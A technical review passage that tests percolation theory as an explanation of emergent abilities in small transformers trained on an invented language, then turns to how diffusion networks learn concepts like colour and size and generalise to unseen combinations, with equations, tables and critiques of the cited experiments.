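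$$S_E=1-e^{-|K|p\,S_K},\qquad S_K=1-e^{-|E|p\,S_E}$$

With only one kind of node, the two equations become *S* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*zS*</sup>, where *z* is now the average number of links per node. Newman and colleagues derive this as the classic result for random graphs. *S* = 0 is always a solution. Above the threshold there is also a positive solution, which gives the size of the giant component.

An entity and a property that are both in the giant component have a path between them. The share of all pairs with such a path is therefore about S<sub>E</sub> × S<sub>K</sub>. For a class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the equations give these values:

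| Links, relative to threshold | Links in the class | Entities in the giant component | Properties in it | Pairs joined by a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 402 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.05 | 423 | 15% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 1.1 | 443 | 28% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| 1.2 | 483 | 47% | 12% | 5.6% |
| 1.5 | 604 | 79% | 23% | 18% |
| 2 | 805 | 96% | 35% | 33% |

At twice the threshold, the data directly contain only 0.5% of the pairs in the class, but paths connect 33% of them. This gap makes percolation an attractive model of generalisation. By this stage, nearly every property with at least one link is in the giant component, so further growth comes mostly from properties that had no links before.

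### A continuous transition

Just above the threshold, each extra 1% of links adds about 3.3% of the entities and 0.7% of the properties to the giant component. To see why the growth is linear, expand the exponentials for small S<sub>E</sub> and S<sub>K</sub> and combine the two equations. The result has the form

$$S_E\left(|E||K|p^2-1\right)\approx c\,S_E^2$$

where *c* is a positive constant. Dividing by S<sub>E</sub> leaves a size proportional to the distance above the threshold. S<sub>K</sub> follows the same rule with a different constant. The share of joined pairs is the product of the two, so it starts out proportional to the *square* of the distance. In the table, going from 5% to 10% above the threshold nearly doubles each side of the giant component and multiplies the joined pairs by about 3.5.

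Physicists distinguish discontinuous (first-order) transitions from continuous (second-order) ones. Boiling water at a fixed pressure is a discontinuous transition because the density drops directly from one value to a much lower one. Percolation on a random graph is continuous. Its order parameter, a quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and grows from zero on the other, is the size of the giant component. The growth rate of this size changes abruptly at the threshold, but the size itself doesn't jump. The share of joined pairs rises more gradually, because its growth rate also starts from zero.

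The published version of Lubana and colleagues' definition of emergence requires "discontinuous improvement" on a task. Their preprint used the word "nonlinear" instead, and only that wording fits the percolation model. If a network's accuracy on unseen pairs followed the share of joined pairs, it would stay flat at first and then start to rise gradually. A discontinuous jump in accuracy would need some further cause.

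The giant component doesn't always grow linearly just above the threshold. Lubana and colleagues note that if a few nodes have very many links, so that the share of nodes with *k* links falls like *k*<sup>−*γ*</sup> with *γ* between 3 and 4, the component grows like the distance above the threshold to the power 1/(*γ* − 3). This exponent is greater than 1, so growth just above the threshold is slower than linear.

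### Finite graphs blur the threshold

A sharp threshold exists only in the limit of infinitely large graphs. *Component behaviour and excess of random bipartite graphs near the critical point* (2021) studies graphs with *n* nodes on each side, where the critical probability is 1/*n*. Slightly above it, at (1 + *ε*)/*n*, the giant component has about 2*εn* nodes on each side. At the threshold itself, the largest clusters have on the order of *n*<sup>2/3</sup> nodes. For a million nodes that is 10,000, or 1%. For 90 it is about 20, or more than a fifth, whereas the equations for infinite graphs give zero. A single class of 90 entities could therefore differ widely from the averages in the first rows of the table.

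Blasiak and Durrett give a small real example, in which they draw a bipartite graph between the chromosomes of two species and link chromosomes that share related material. For humans and elephants, |E||K|*p*² is about 1.7, well above the threshold. One cluster contains 32 of the 49 chromosomes, but Blasiak and Durrett say it is hard to recognise a giant component in such a small graph. For humans and dogs, the value is 4.2, and only three isolated pairs lie outside the giant component.

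Full connection takes many more links than a giant component does, because a single node without links prevents it. By a formula that Blasiak and Durrett quote, it takes about *M* ln(*M* + *N*) links, where *M* is the number of nodes on the larger side and *N* the number on the smaller. For 1,800 properties and 90 entities this is roughly 13,600 links, 34 times the percolation threshold. A network that relied on paths alone would start to generalise long before it could handle the whole class.

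### The density and propagation matrices

Lubana and colleagues write the same idea in matrices. The concept density matrix *D* has a row for each entity and a column for each property, and each entry is a number between 0 and 1 for how much data there is on that pair. Their example has the rows man, lawyer and telephone and the columns walk, stoic and ring:

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

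The data contain walking men, stoic men, walking lawyers and ringing telephones. To find which other pairs these could support, Lubana and colleagues define the concept propagation matrix of order *n*,

$$T^{(n)}=(DD^{T})^{n}D$$

where *D*<sup>T</sup> is *D* with its rows and columns exchanged. The entries of *DD*<sup>T</sup> count the properties that two entities share. Man and lawyer share one (walk), and telephone shares none with either. Multiplying by *D* once more moves from each entity to the properties of the entities it resembles:

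$$DD^{T}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&0\\2&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The entry for "stoic lawyer" was 0 in *D* and is 1 in *T*<sup>(1)</sup>, because a single path of three links joins "lawyer" to "stoic" through "walk" and "man". An entry of *T*<sup>(*n*)</sup> counts the paths of 2*n* + 1 links between an entity and a property, including those that double back. "Ringing lawyer" stays at 0 for every *n*, because no path exists. Percolation theory applies when *n* is unlimited, so that the share of nonzero entries is the share of pairs joined by a path.

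A single extra link can greatly change what is reachable. In British English, a lawyer can also ring a client. If the data contained one such sentence, walking telephones would become reachable at *n* = 1 and stoic telephones at *n* = 2. The invented language avoids this problem because its classes share no entities or properties.

### What the analogy assumes about the network

The matrices describe which pairs the data could support, but working out what a network learns takes further assumptions. One is that any path is good enough, however long it is and however few properties its entities share. In the invented language, a path can never lead to a wrong answer, because every entity of a class may go with every property of that class. Outside it, the same reasoning often fails. For example, penguins share wings with sparrows, and sparrows fly, but penguins don't.

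The assumption that paths can be any length matters more for the threshold. At twice the threshold, an average entity in a class has about 9 known properties, and *n* = 1 adds about 36. The total is 2.5% of the 1,800 properties, far below the 33% of pairs that paths of any length join. If *n* is fixed, the number of reachable pairs rises smoothly with *p*, and there is no threshold. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the correspondence with percolation is exact only for infinitely many steps. A network might not have to follow a long chain each time it produces a sentence, since training could gradually give similar internal representations to entities that share properties. But the matrices don't describe such a process, so that idea would need separate evidence.

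Research on community detection, which Lubana and colleagues cite in the preprint, gives some independent support for the square root. Community detection is the problem of recovering hidden groups from a random graph. The density at which this becomes possible in a bipartite graph depends on |E| and |K| in the same way as *p*<sub>c</sub>. The prediction might therefore hold even for a network that infers classes statistically and never follows a path.

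The model also assumes that a network learns a link from one sentence. Near the threshold only about one pair in 400 has appeared, so hardly any pair has appeared twice, and the number of learned links grows in proportion to training time. The onset time should then be proportional to √(|E||K|). If the network instead needed two appearances of a pair to learn the link, the number of learned links would grow with the square of training time, and the onset time would be proportional to (|E||K|)<sup>3/4</sup>. Quadrupling the number of properties would then multiply the onset time by 2.8 instead of 2. If it needed four appearances, the factor would be 3.4. Lubana and colleagues assume at least four in a separate estimate of how well pure memorisation could do. That is hard to reconcile with the assumption that one sentence is enough, and measuring how the onset time changes with the number of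 properties is a way to distinguish between the two.

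## Did transformers trained on an invented language behave as percolation predicts?

Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers on an invented language, varied the number of properties, and measured when each network began to match properties with the right entities. The onset scaled roughly with the square root of the number of properties, as percolation theory predicts. But by their figures for the training data, the graph passed its percolation threshold at about step 130, thousands of steps before the networks improved.

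### How the language works

A program writes each sentence in two stages. First, a grammar produces a pattern of parts of speech, such as adjective, subject, linking verb, descriptor. Its rules have fixed probabilities. For example, a verb phrase is a linking verb with a descriptor 40% of the time, a verb with an object 40% of the time, and two shorter verb phrases joined by a conjunction 20% of the time. Then the program fills in the words, which are arbitrary labels such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496", so the examples of stoic men and ringing telephones are only illustrations.

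In the second stage, type constraints restrict which words can occur together. Descriptive constraints determine which properties an entity can have, and relative constraints determine which subjects and objects a verb can take. The standard language has the same 900 entities, 18,000 properties and ten classes as the earlier calculation, but only 200 verbs. The classes permit 1.62 million entity-property pairs. The training data draw on a random 15% of these, or 243,000 pairs, which gives each entity 270 properties. The other 1.38 million never appear in training, so the network has to infer the classes to treat them as valid.

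The networks were tiny, with two layers, two attention heads per layer, and 128 numbers to represent each token. Lubana and colleagues trained them for up to 100,000 steps, with 128 new sentences at every step. In 80% of the examples, the task was free generation, or writing any valid sentence. Another 10% were unscrambling, or putting a sentence's shuffled words back in order. The last 10% were conditional generation, or writing a valid sentence that contains a few given words. Most results are averages over three seeds, and each evaluation used 1,000 strings.

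### Their definition of emergence

Lubana and colleagues call an ability emergent if it meets three conditions:

- Performance on a task that requires the ability improves discontinuously.
- Several tasks improve in this way at the same time.
- The improvement coincides with the network learning a general regularity in the data.

This definition is modeled on physics, where one change of structure, such as the formation of a crystal, alters many properties of a material at once. The reference to a regularity is the most useful part of the definition. If researchers can identify the regularity that a group of tasks depends on, they can test for it directly and use the test to anticipate when performance on those tasks will improve in another training run. Here the regularities are the grammar and the type constraints, and the order parameters are the shares of generated sentences that obey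 them.

The word "discontinuously" is too strict. The preprint required only "nonlinear" improvement, and a giant component grows continuously from zero. The word also fits some of the experiment's curves badly.

### Three phases of learning

The networks began to write grammatical sentences after about 100 steps, and grammaticality first peaked around step 1,000. At that point, accuracy on relative constraints rose from almost zero to perfect, and the loss on every task dropped, most clearly in free generation. Soon afterwards, unscrambling and conditional generation improved suddenly. The gain in unscrambling came mainly from sentences that connect a subject to an object through a verb. Accuracy on descriptive constraints stayed slightly above 10%, the accuracy expected from choosing descriptors at random when there are ten equal classes.

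Near step 10,000, descriptive accuracy began to rise from this plateau, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Unscrambling and conditional generation followed soon after. Descriptive accuracy eventually reached 30–35%.

The change at step 1,000 looks like a jump, but the one near step 10,000, which percolation is supposed to explain, is a change of slope. Logarithmic growth is slow, because each gain of the same size takes several times as many steps as the last. Percolation would produce a different curve, in which the share of pairs joined by a path accelerates just above the threshold and levels off later.

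The main text puts this change on the order of 10,000 steps, but that figure could be off by a factor of three or more. In the preprint's appendices, Lubana and colleagues place a second bend in the unscrambling and conditional-generation losses between steps 1,000 and 7,000, depending on the number of properties, and match it to the improvement in type constraints. They also report that attention to the subject of a descriptive sentence rises substantially only after step 30,000.

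Word frequency alone might explain why the networks learned relative constraints so much earlier. Given the grammar's probabilities, an average verb would have appeared about 400 times by step 1,000, and an average descriptor fewer than five times.

### Could the networks have memorised the pairs?

Lubana and colleagues argue that 30–35% is too high for a network that only remembers pairs it has seen. Their ceiling for such a network is

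$$0.1+f\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{0.25\,B\,t\,|C|}{|E||K|\,R\,f}\right)$$

where *f* = 0.15 is the share of permitted pairs in the training data, *B* = 128 is the number of sentences per step, *t* is the step, |C| is the number of classes, and *R* is how many times the network must see a pair to remember it. The factor 0.25 is their estimate of the share of sentences that are descriptive. (The paper prints "max" for "min", but "max" would put the ceiling at 25% or more from the first step.) At step 10,000, the ceiling is 15% if *R* is 4 and 20% if *R* is 2, and these are the two figures they compare with the observed accuracy.

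However, the networks had not reached 30–35% at step 10,000. The ceiling rises during training and, with *R* = 4, reaches its maximum of 25% near step 30,000. The networks' margin over the ceiling is then 5 to 10 percentage points.

A more serious problem is that the ceiling doesn't apply to free generation. It is right for a test in which the experimenter picks a valid pair at random and checks whether the network accepts it, because only 15% of such pairs were available to memorise. In free generation, the network produces the pair itself. A network that had memorised ten properties of "man" and used only those would never make a mistake about men, however many other valid properties it had missed. By step 30,000, about 56% of the pairs in the training data have appeared at least four times. A network that remembered only these, and guessed the rest of the time, could score about 60%. So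 an accuracy of 30–35% in free generation doesn't show that the networks had learned anything more than memorised pairs.

The preprint contains better evidence. Lubana and colleagues compared the probabilities the networks assigned to four kinds of sentence: those with pairs from the training data, those with any pairs the classes permit, those that break the type constraints, and those with the words in the wrong order. The networks assigned only very slightly higher probabilities to sentences with training pairs than to sentences with any permitted pairs, although 85% of the permitted pairs were absent from the training data. Just as both kinds became more likely, sentences that broke the type constraints became much less likely.

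We would expect this result if the networks had learned classes. But the description of the test does not separate descriptive constraints from relative ones, so some of the effect could come from verbs, which the networks learned early. A clean test would use only descriptive sentences and compare unseen valid pairs with invalid ones.

Explanations of grokking may be more relevant here than Lubana and colleagues suggest, because the networks could be memorising pairs. They set grokking aside because sentences hardly ever repeat during training, but pairs do. By the end of training, each of the 243,000 pairs has appeared about 13 times on average, and the other 1.38 million have never appeared. The pairs are therefore split into a fixed training set and a held-out set.

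### The square-root prediction

The number of descriptive sentences per step doesn't depend on how many properties the language has. If seeing a link once is enough to learn it, the onset should therefore come at a step proportional to √(|E||K|), as in the earlier calculation.

Lubana and colleagues tested this with 16 values of |K|, from 14,800 to 38,800. They plotted each network's performance against *t*/|K|<sup>*α*</sup> and looked for the exponent *α* that made the curves bend at the same place. If the onset is proportional to |K|<sup>*α*</sup>, dividing the steps by |K|<sup>*α*</sup> should remove the differences between languages. They also repeated the whole series with 1,800 entities, and again with two classes instead of ten. These are the exponents they report:

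| Task and measure | 900 entities, 10 classes | 1,800 entities, 10 classes | 900 entities, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation: descriptive accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Free generation: probability of a valid property | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Unscrambling: accuracy | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Unscrambling: rank of the correct property | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unscrambling: log-likelihood of the sentence | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

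The theory's main success is the 0.5 for descriptive accuracy in all three series. Relative constraints serve as a control. The onset for verbs did not move when the number of descriptive properties changed, so something specific to descriptive properties caused the delay.

The evidence for the exact value is much weaker. Lubana and colleagues judged the alignment by eye and sometimes also rescaled the vertical axis by another power of |K|. This rescaling makes sense because a network has to spread its probability over more words when there are more properties, but it gives the fit a second adjustable exponent. For the probability of a valid property, they write that an exponent between 0.5 and 1.0 gives the best alignment, and they prefer 0.5 because the bends line up better on the original vertical axis.

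The range of |K| is also narrow, with the largest value only 2.6 times the smallest. Over that range, an exponent of 0.5 delays the onset by a factor of 1.6, and an exponent of 1 delays it by a factor of 2.6. The difference is probably visible by eye when the onset is a clear jump, but harder to see when it is a gentle change of slope.

For unscrambling, the researchers checked the alignment numerically. They fitted each accuracy curve with two straight lines, took the point where the lines met as the onset, and obtained an exponent of 1.4, close to the 1.5 they had found by eye. They did not do this for free generation because they found it difficult to define a suitable fitting procedure, so the free-generation exponent, which is the one that supports the percolation theory, has neither a numerical estimate nor an error bar.

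### Why is unscrambling so different?

Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for the exponent of 1.5, but suggest that the network must also learn a mechanism for unscrambling, which adds a delay. An exponent above 1 is striking because the average number of times a pair has appeared is proportional to *t*/|K|. If the onset grows like |K|<sup>1.5</sup>, each pair must appear more often in larger languages before the network improves. Counting links to a threshold can't produce this, whatever fixed number of repetitions is required.

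The test may also not require knowledge of classes. To measure accuracy on descriptive sentences, they used sentences of at most six tokens, nearly all of which are descriptive. Their example contains one subject, one descriptor, one linking verb and an adjective for each noun-like word, and the parts of speech alone determine the order. A network could order the words correctly without knowing whether the descriptor suits the subject, though it would need to recognise thousands of rare words as descriptors and copy the right one.

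The two exponents also conflict with the definition of emergence. If the onset of descriptive accuracy grows like |K|<sup>0.5</sup> and the onset of unscrambling like |K|<sup>1.5</sup>, the ratio of the second to the first grows in proportion to |K|. Two improvements that nearly coincide at 18,000 properties would be far apart at a million, so they would no longer count as simultaneous.

### The threshold came too early

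The theory predicts how the onset shifts, but not its absolute position. Still, the paper gives enough information to calculate when the training data crossed the threshold.

Each training step has 128 sentences, a quarter of them descriptive, which gives the network about 32 entity-property pairs. At that rate, it reaches the threshold for all ten classes together, 4,025 pairs, after about 126 steps. (The printed grammar implies about 85 descriptive phrases per step, in which case the network would reach the threshold at step 47.) By step 1,000, paths connect roughly 80% of all permitted pairs, but the networks' descriptive accuracy is still near chance.

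By step 10,000, the networks have trained on 320,000 descriptive sentences containing about 178,000 different pairs, or 44 times the threshold. Nearly every entity and property of a class then belongs to one cluster. The graph's giant component has finished growing by about the time the networks begin to improve, so the improvement can't start at the moment when the *data* percolate.

The theory can survive only if seeing a pair once is not enough to learn the link. Suppose the network needs to see a pair *R* times. The average number of sightings per pair is proportional to *t*/|K|. While this number is small, the share of pairs with at least *R* sightings is proportional to (*t*/|K|)<sup>*R*</sup>. To reach the threshold, this share has to be proportional to |K|<sup>−1/2</sup>, which gives

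$$t\propto |K|^{\,1-\frac{1}{2R}}$$

The table gives the crossing times for the standard language and the exponents for the tested range of |K|. The exponents are slightly below the formula's because sightings of each pair are no longer rare by the crossing times.

| Sightings needed to learn a link | Step at which learned links reach the threshold | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.73 |
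| 3 | 4,000 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 7,300 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 11,000 | 0.87 |

Requiring five sightings would put the onset at about the right step but raise the exponent to 0.87. Requiring only one gives the reported exponent but puts the onset almost a hundred times too early. If the network sees 85 pairs per step instead of 32, matching the observed onset would take eight or nine sightings, and the exponent would be even higher.

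### What could "learning a link" mean?

We could keep the square root by supposing that each sentence has a small, fixed chance of teaching the network a usable link. The number of learned links would still grow in proportion to *t*, and a chance of about 1 in 80 would move the crossing from step 126 to step 10,000. This seems an odd description of training, because each example usually changes a network's parameters a little, so repetitions add up. It also predicts too much success later. By step 100,000, paths of learned links would connect almost 90% of the permitted pairs, but the reported accuracy is 30–35%.

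Early sentences might also contribute fewer links, because the networks are still learning grammar. A fixed delay before links start to accumulate would lower the apparent exponent. But to lower it from 0.87 to 0.5, the delay would have to take up more than 40% of the time before onset, and the networks had largely learned the grammar after 1,000 of the 10,000 steps.

The attention patterns in the preprint suggest another possible cause. Lubana and colleagues found that the linking verb and the descriptor attended little to the subject between steps 5,000 and 30,000. If a network hardly uses the subject when producing a descriptor, it can't apply what it has learned about the pair, however well connected the graph is. The onset could then depend on how long the network takes to learn to attend to the subject. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*,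 study this kind of delay in small transformers, including how it depends on data distribution and repetition. The two accounts are compatible, since attending to the subject helps a network little until it has begun to learn which properties suit that subject.

### Other theories give the same exponent

Even a precise measurement of 0.5 would not single out percolation. Florescu and Perkins (2015), in *Spectral Thresholds in the Bipartite Stochastic Block Model*, work out the community-detection threshold mentioned earlier for a bipartite graph with two groups of about equal size on each side. A link between matching groups has probability *δp*, and a link between non-matching groups has probability (2 − *δ*)*p*. When one side is much larger than the other, they prove that an efficient algorithm can do better than guessing at the groups on the smaller side if *p* is above

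$$\frac{1}{(\delta-1)^2\sqrt{n_1n_2}}$$

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of nodes on the two sides. Below this value, no algorithm can.

If *δ* is 2, non-matching groups have no links, as in the invented language. The formula then gives exactly the percolation threshold. This makes sense because without a giant component there are only small fragments, and nothing shows which of them belong together. If *δ* is 1.5, so that a quarter of the links join non-matching groups, the threshold is four times as high but depends on *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> in the same way.

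In that second case, the giant component appears well before the groups become detectable. Experimenters could use this gap to tell the two theories apart by adding misleading pairs to the training data, such as telephones that walk. The extra pairs would not delay percolation, because every link helps to connect the graph, but they should delay improvement in a network that infers classes statistically.

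The exponent also depends on the method of inference. A standard way to find groups is the singular value decomposition, which finds the strongest patterns in the whole table of links. Florescu and Perkins show that in very unbalanced graphs this method fails at the threshold above, because its strongest patterns concentrate on a small fraction of the nodes. The number of links it needs grows like *n*<sub>1</sub><sup>1/3</sup>*n*<sub>2</sub><sup>2/3</sup>, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also show that the requirement falls back close to the square root if the table is first multiplied by its transpose, which gives a matrix that counts shared neighbours, and the diagonal of that matrix is set to zero.

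This matters for the propagation matrix, (*DD*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>*D*, because repeated multiplication by *DD*<sup>T</sup> makes the strongest singular patterns dominate. Lubana and colleagues derive square-root growth by considering only which entries are nonzero. A network that relied on the *size* of the entries would behave more like the ordinary singular value decomposition, and its onset might grow like |K|<sup>2/3</sup>. Across the tested languages, that would delay the onset by a factor of 1.9 instead of 1.6, which is too close to distinguish by eye. The proofs assume a graph far more unbalanced than this one, which has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so they only suggest what could happen here.

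### Predictions that Lubana and colleagues did not check

The formula √(|E||K|) depends equally on the numbers of entities and properties, but Lubana and colleagues estimated exponents only for |K|. They trained networks with 900 and 1,800 entities, and percolation predicts that, at the same |K|, those with 1,800 will take 1.4 times as long to start improving. They report that the exponent for |K| stayed at 0.5 when they doubled the entities, but they do not compare the onset times.

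The runs with two classes could be even more informative, because comparing them with the ten-class runs would directly test what it takes to learn a link. If one sighting is enough, or if the model has a fixed chance of learning the link at each sighting, the onset should not move, since the total threshold is the same. But two larger classes permit five times as many pairs, so each pair appears less often. If a link takes five sightings, the onset should therefore come more than three times later with two classes. Comparing the curves would require some care because chance accuracy is 50% with two classes.

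*The Concept Percolation Hypothesis*, an earlier workshop version by Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), described the theory as qualitative, and the published paper's conclusion still claims only a "strong qualitative match". A later summary, *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes a stronger claim, that a capability appears if and only if a graph of learned regularities percolates, but it adds no new experiment. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published independent replication of the exponent, although the code is public and a run without the slow conditional-generation tests takes about 12 hours.

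## What decides which concept is learned first, and why does learning change direction?

In Okawa and colleagues' experiment, blue was about as rare in the training data as small or triangular, yet the network took much longer to learn it. To explain this, Park and colleagues propose that a network learns a concept sooner if changing that concept changes the image more. They also found that a network learning to draw an unseen combination first draws a familiar object that is only partly right, then abruptly changes direction. Their equation describes this turn without explaining it, but later work by an overlapping group derives something close to it from how very simple networks learn.

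### Concepts as coordinates

A concept space is a coordinate system with one axis for each concept, so a kind of object, such as a small red circle, is a point in it. Park and colleagues define it using a vector *z*, which lists the values of all the concepts, and a process *G*, which turns *z* into an image *G*(*z*). They assume that the concepts vary independently and that each image determines its *z*. A model has the capability to alter a concept if, for any class in its training data, it can also produce the class that differs only in that concept. The definition doesn't specify how the experimenter gets the model to produce that class.

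The idea works for any number of concepts with any number of values, and *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) defines it that way. The paper notes that no single list of concepts captures everything in the world, but the list for coloured circles is complete because the experimenter wrote it.

The main experiment uses only circles, which vary in two concepts, colour and size. The first digit of each label gives the colour (0 for red, 1 for blue) and the second gives the size (0 for large, 1 for small). The network trains on 2,048 images each of 00 (large red), 10 (large blue) and 01 (small red), and is tested on whether it can produce 11 (small blue). (One passage in the paper swaps 01 and 10, but the paper's graphs use the order given here.) The prompt is four numbers, which give the amounts of red, green and blue and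 the size.

Colour and size are independent in the full space, but every blue circle in the training data is large. The three training classes are therefore consistent with separate rules for colour and size, and also with a rule that blue circles are large. A network that fits the training images perfectly could still draw the wrong image for 11, the small blue circle.

### Concept signal

The concept signal of concept *i* is |∂*G*/∂*z*<sub>*i*</sub>|, which measures how strongly the image changes when that concept changes slightly. The training loss penalises squared errors, so the loss from ignoring a concept depends on its signal. In the weakest colour setting that Park and colleagues describe, red is (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and blue is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). They differ by 0.2 in two channels, so the squared difference is 0.08 per pixel. In a strong setting, the shades are (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1,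 0.1, 0.9), and the squared difference is 1.28, so ignoring colour adds 16 times as much to the loss.

They varied the contrast between red and blue, and separately the difference between large and small, and counted the training steps until the network reached 80% accuracy on class 11. The network learned colour faster when the contrast was greater, and size faster when the sizes were further apart. Whenever they moved two shades closer together, they also narrowed the spread of shades within each class in proportion, because otherwise a network might have reached the unseen class by ordinary interpolation.

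This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, because everything else about the data stayed the same. It is weaker evidence for the exact relationship, since the published graph covers only about a twofold range of pixel differences for colour and a threefold range for size. When background colour was added as a third concept, changing one concept's signal had the largest effect on how fast that concept was learned, but it also changed the learning speed of the others.

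It is less clear that concept signal solves the original puzzle about blue. A circle and a triangle of similar size share most of their pixels, while changing red to blue affects every pixel of the object. If the shades were vivid, colour could easily have a stronger signal than shape by a simple count of pixel differences, but Okawa and colleagues' network learned shape first.

### The nearest familiar object, then a turn

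When Park and colleagues prompted a partly trained network for a small blue circle, it drew small red circles if size had the stronger signal and large blue ones if colour did. They call this "concept memorisation", meaning that the network responds to an unseen prompt as if it named the trained class that shares the prompt's strongest concept. A text-to-image model could do the same with an unfamiliar description if its developers stopped training early.

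Plotting colour accuracy on the horizontal axis and size accuracy on the vertical axis turns each training run into a path. With a strong size signal, the path for class 11 first heads for the top left corner, which represents the small red circle, a trained class. Then it bends sharply towards the top right corner, which represents the small blue circle. The more unequal the two signals, the closer the path gets to the trained class before it turns, and the longer the network takes to reach the small blue circle.

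The turn does not show up in the loss on the training classes or in accuracy on class 11, which requires both concepts and so stays low until the network has nearly finished learning. Park and colleagues argue that the network becomes able to combine the two concepts at the turn, because interventions start to make it produce small blue circles at about that point.

They also write that a network will learn to produce new combinations if it has enough time, but their other experiments make this look optimistic. In one with three concepts, of which size was the strongest, the network still got two of the unseen classes wrong after 80,000 steps, although their paths had turned. In another, they trained a network on CelebA photographs of smiling men, unsmiling men and unsmiling women, then asked it for smiling women. The path first followed that of the unsmiling women and later turned, but movement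 towards one concept came at the expense of the other. After 2 million steps, or about 1,400 passes through 90,000 photographs, the network still hadn't fully learned the combination.

### An equation with the turning time built in

Park and colleagues reproduce the paths with a small set of equations. Let *z*<sub>1</sub> be the network's progress on colour and *z*<sub>2</sub> its progress on size, both from 0 to 1. They assume that the point (*z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub>) slides downhill on an energy function. For a stronger size signal it is

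$$L=\frac{1}{2a}\big(d(t)-z_1\big)^2+\frac{a}{2}\big(1-z_2\big)^2,\qquad d(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-\hat t)}}$$

where *a* depends on the difference between the signals. (The paper prints this form for the case in which colour is stronger. With the starting targets it gives, *d* would then be constant and the path would never turn, so the two cases seem to be the wrong way round.)

Sliding downhill means that

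$$\frac{dz_1}{dt}=\frac{d(t)-z_1}{a},\qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt}=a\,(1-z_2)$$

Size goes to 1 straight away. Colour follows a target *d*(*t*), which stays near 0 until about time *t̂* and then rises to 1. The path therefore moves first towards the small red circle, stays there until around *t̂*, and then moves towards the small blue one.

The simulated paths look very much like the measured ones, but the equation doesn't predict when the network turns or explain why, because *t̂* is an input. The turn comes at about time 6 when *t̂* = 6 and at about time 60 when *t̂* = 60. The smooth switch from one target to the other is also an assumption.

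### The yellow strawberry

In the experiments so far, every prompt described its image completely, but captions on the web rarely do. People seldom write "red strawberry", for example, and when Park and colleagues prompted the image generator PixArt-α for a yellow strawberry, it produced a red one.

They recreated the problem with circles and triangles in red and blue. They trained the network on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, but masked the word for "red" in some of the red-triangle prompts. They then tested it with an unmasked prompt for a blue triangle. With no masking in the training data, the network drew the blue triangle correctly. As they masked more of the prompts, the network needed more training steps to reach 80% accuracy, and the triangles it drew shifted from blue through purple to red. When they masked the colour in every red-triangle prompt, the network drew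 only red triangles.

The network has to infer the colour in masked prompts from the shape, and every triangle in its data is red. The word "triangle" therefore comes to mean partly "red", which competes with the word "blue". Park and colleagues model this by lowering the colour target from 1 to 1 − 0.01*α*, where *α* is the percentage of masked prompts. At 50%, the target is halfway between red and blue. This describes the average at best, because individual networks differed. At 50% masking, only three of five networks had failed on ordinary prompts after 2,000 steps.

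Even a little missing information in the training prompts can do harm. In an independent study, *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), Farid, Sahay and colleagues trained a diffusion model on similar coloured shapes and dropped each concept from the prompt 10% of the time. The model usually failed on unseen combinations, even when the test prompts were complete. By contrast, in one of Park and colleagues' experiments, the network received no description for 20% of its training examples, and its path still turned towards the small blue circle. This is probably because a special code marked the empty prompts, so the network could treat them as a separate case and did not have to infer one concept from another.

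### A task simple enough to solve

If a network draws the right image for the prompt (0, 1), a perfect classifier will label the image (0, 1). So in concept space, a good image generator returns its input. *Swing-By Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024) therefore drops the images and trains networks to return the list of numbers they receive.

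The training points form *s* clusters, one for each concept. Cluster *k* is centred at distance *μ*<sub>*k*</sub> from the origin along axis *k*, and its points scatter along that axis with standard deviation *σ*<sub>*k*</sub>. The distance *μ*<sub>*k*</sub> represents concept signal, and *σ*<sub>*k*</sub> represents the diversity of the data. With two concepts, the clusters are centred at (*μ*<sub>1</sub>, 0) and (0, *μ*<sub>2</sub>). The test point is (*μ*<sub>1</sub>, *μ*<sub>2</sub>), a combination that does not appear in the training data.

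A one-layer linear network multiplies its input by a table of weights *W*. To return the input, each diagonal weight, which links a concept to itself, has to become 1, and every other weight has to become 0. The loss from the diagonal weight *w* of concept *k* is ½*a*<sub>*k*</sub>(1 − *w*)², where *a*<sub>*k*</sub> is the average squared value of that coordinate in the training data. All the points contribute *σ*<sub>*k*</sub>² to this average, and the one cluster in *s* that lies on axis *k* adds *μ*<sub>*k*</sub>², so

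$$a_k=\sigma_k^2+\frac{\mu_k^2}{s}$$

Training by gradient descent, the standard step-by-step nudging of the weights, gives d*w*/d*t* = *a*<sub>*k*</sub>(1 − *w*) if the steps are very small. Starting from 0, the solution is

$$w(t)=1-e^{-a_k t}$$

With *μ* = (1, 2), *σ* = 0.05 for both concepts and *s* = 2, the rates are *a*<sub>1</sub> = 0.0025 + 0.5 = 0.5025 and *a*<sub>2</sub> = 0.0025 + 2 = 2.0025. The network therefore learns the second, stronger concept almost four times as fast as the first. When it is 80% of the way to learning the second concept, it is only 33% of the way to learning the first.

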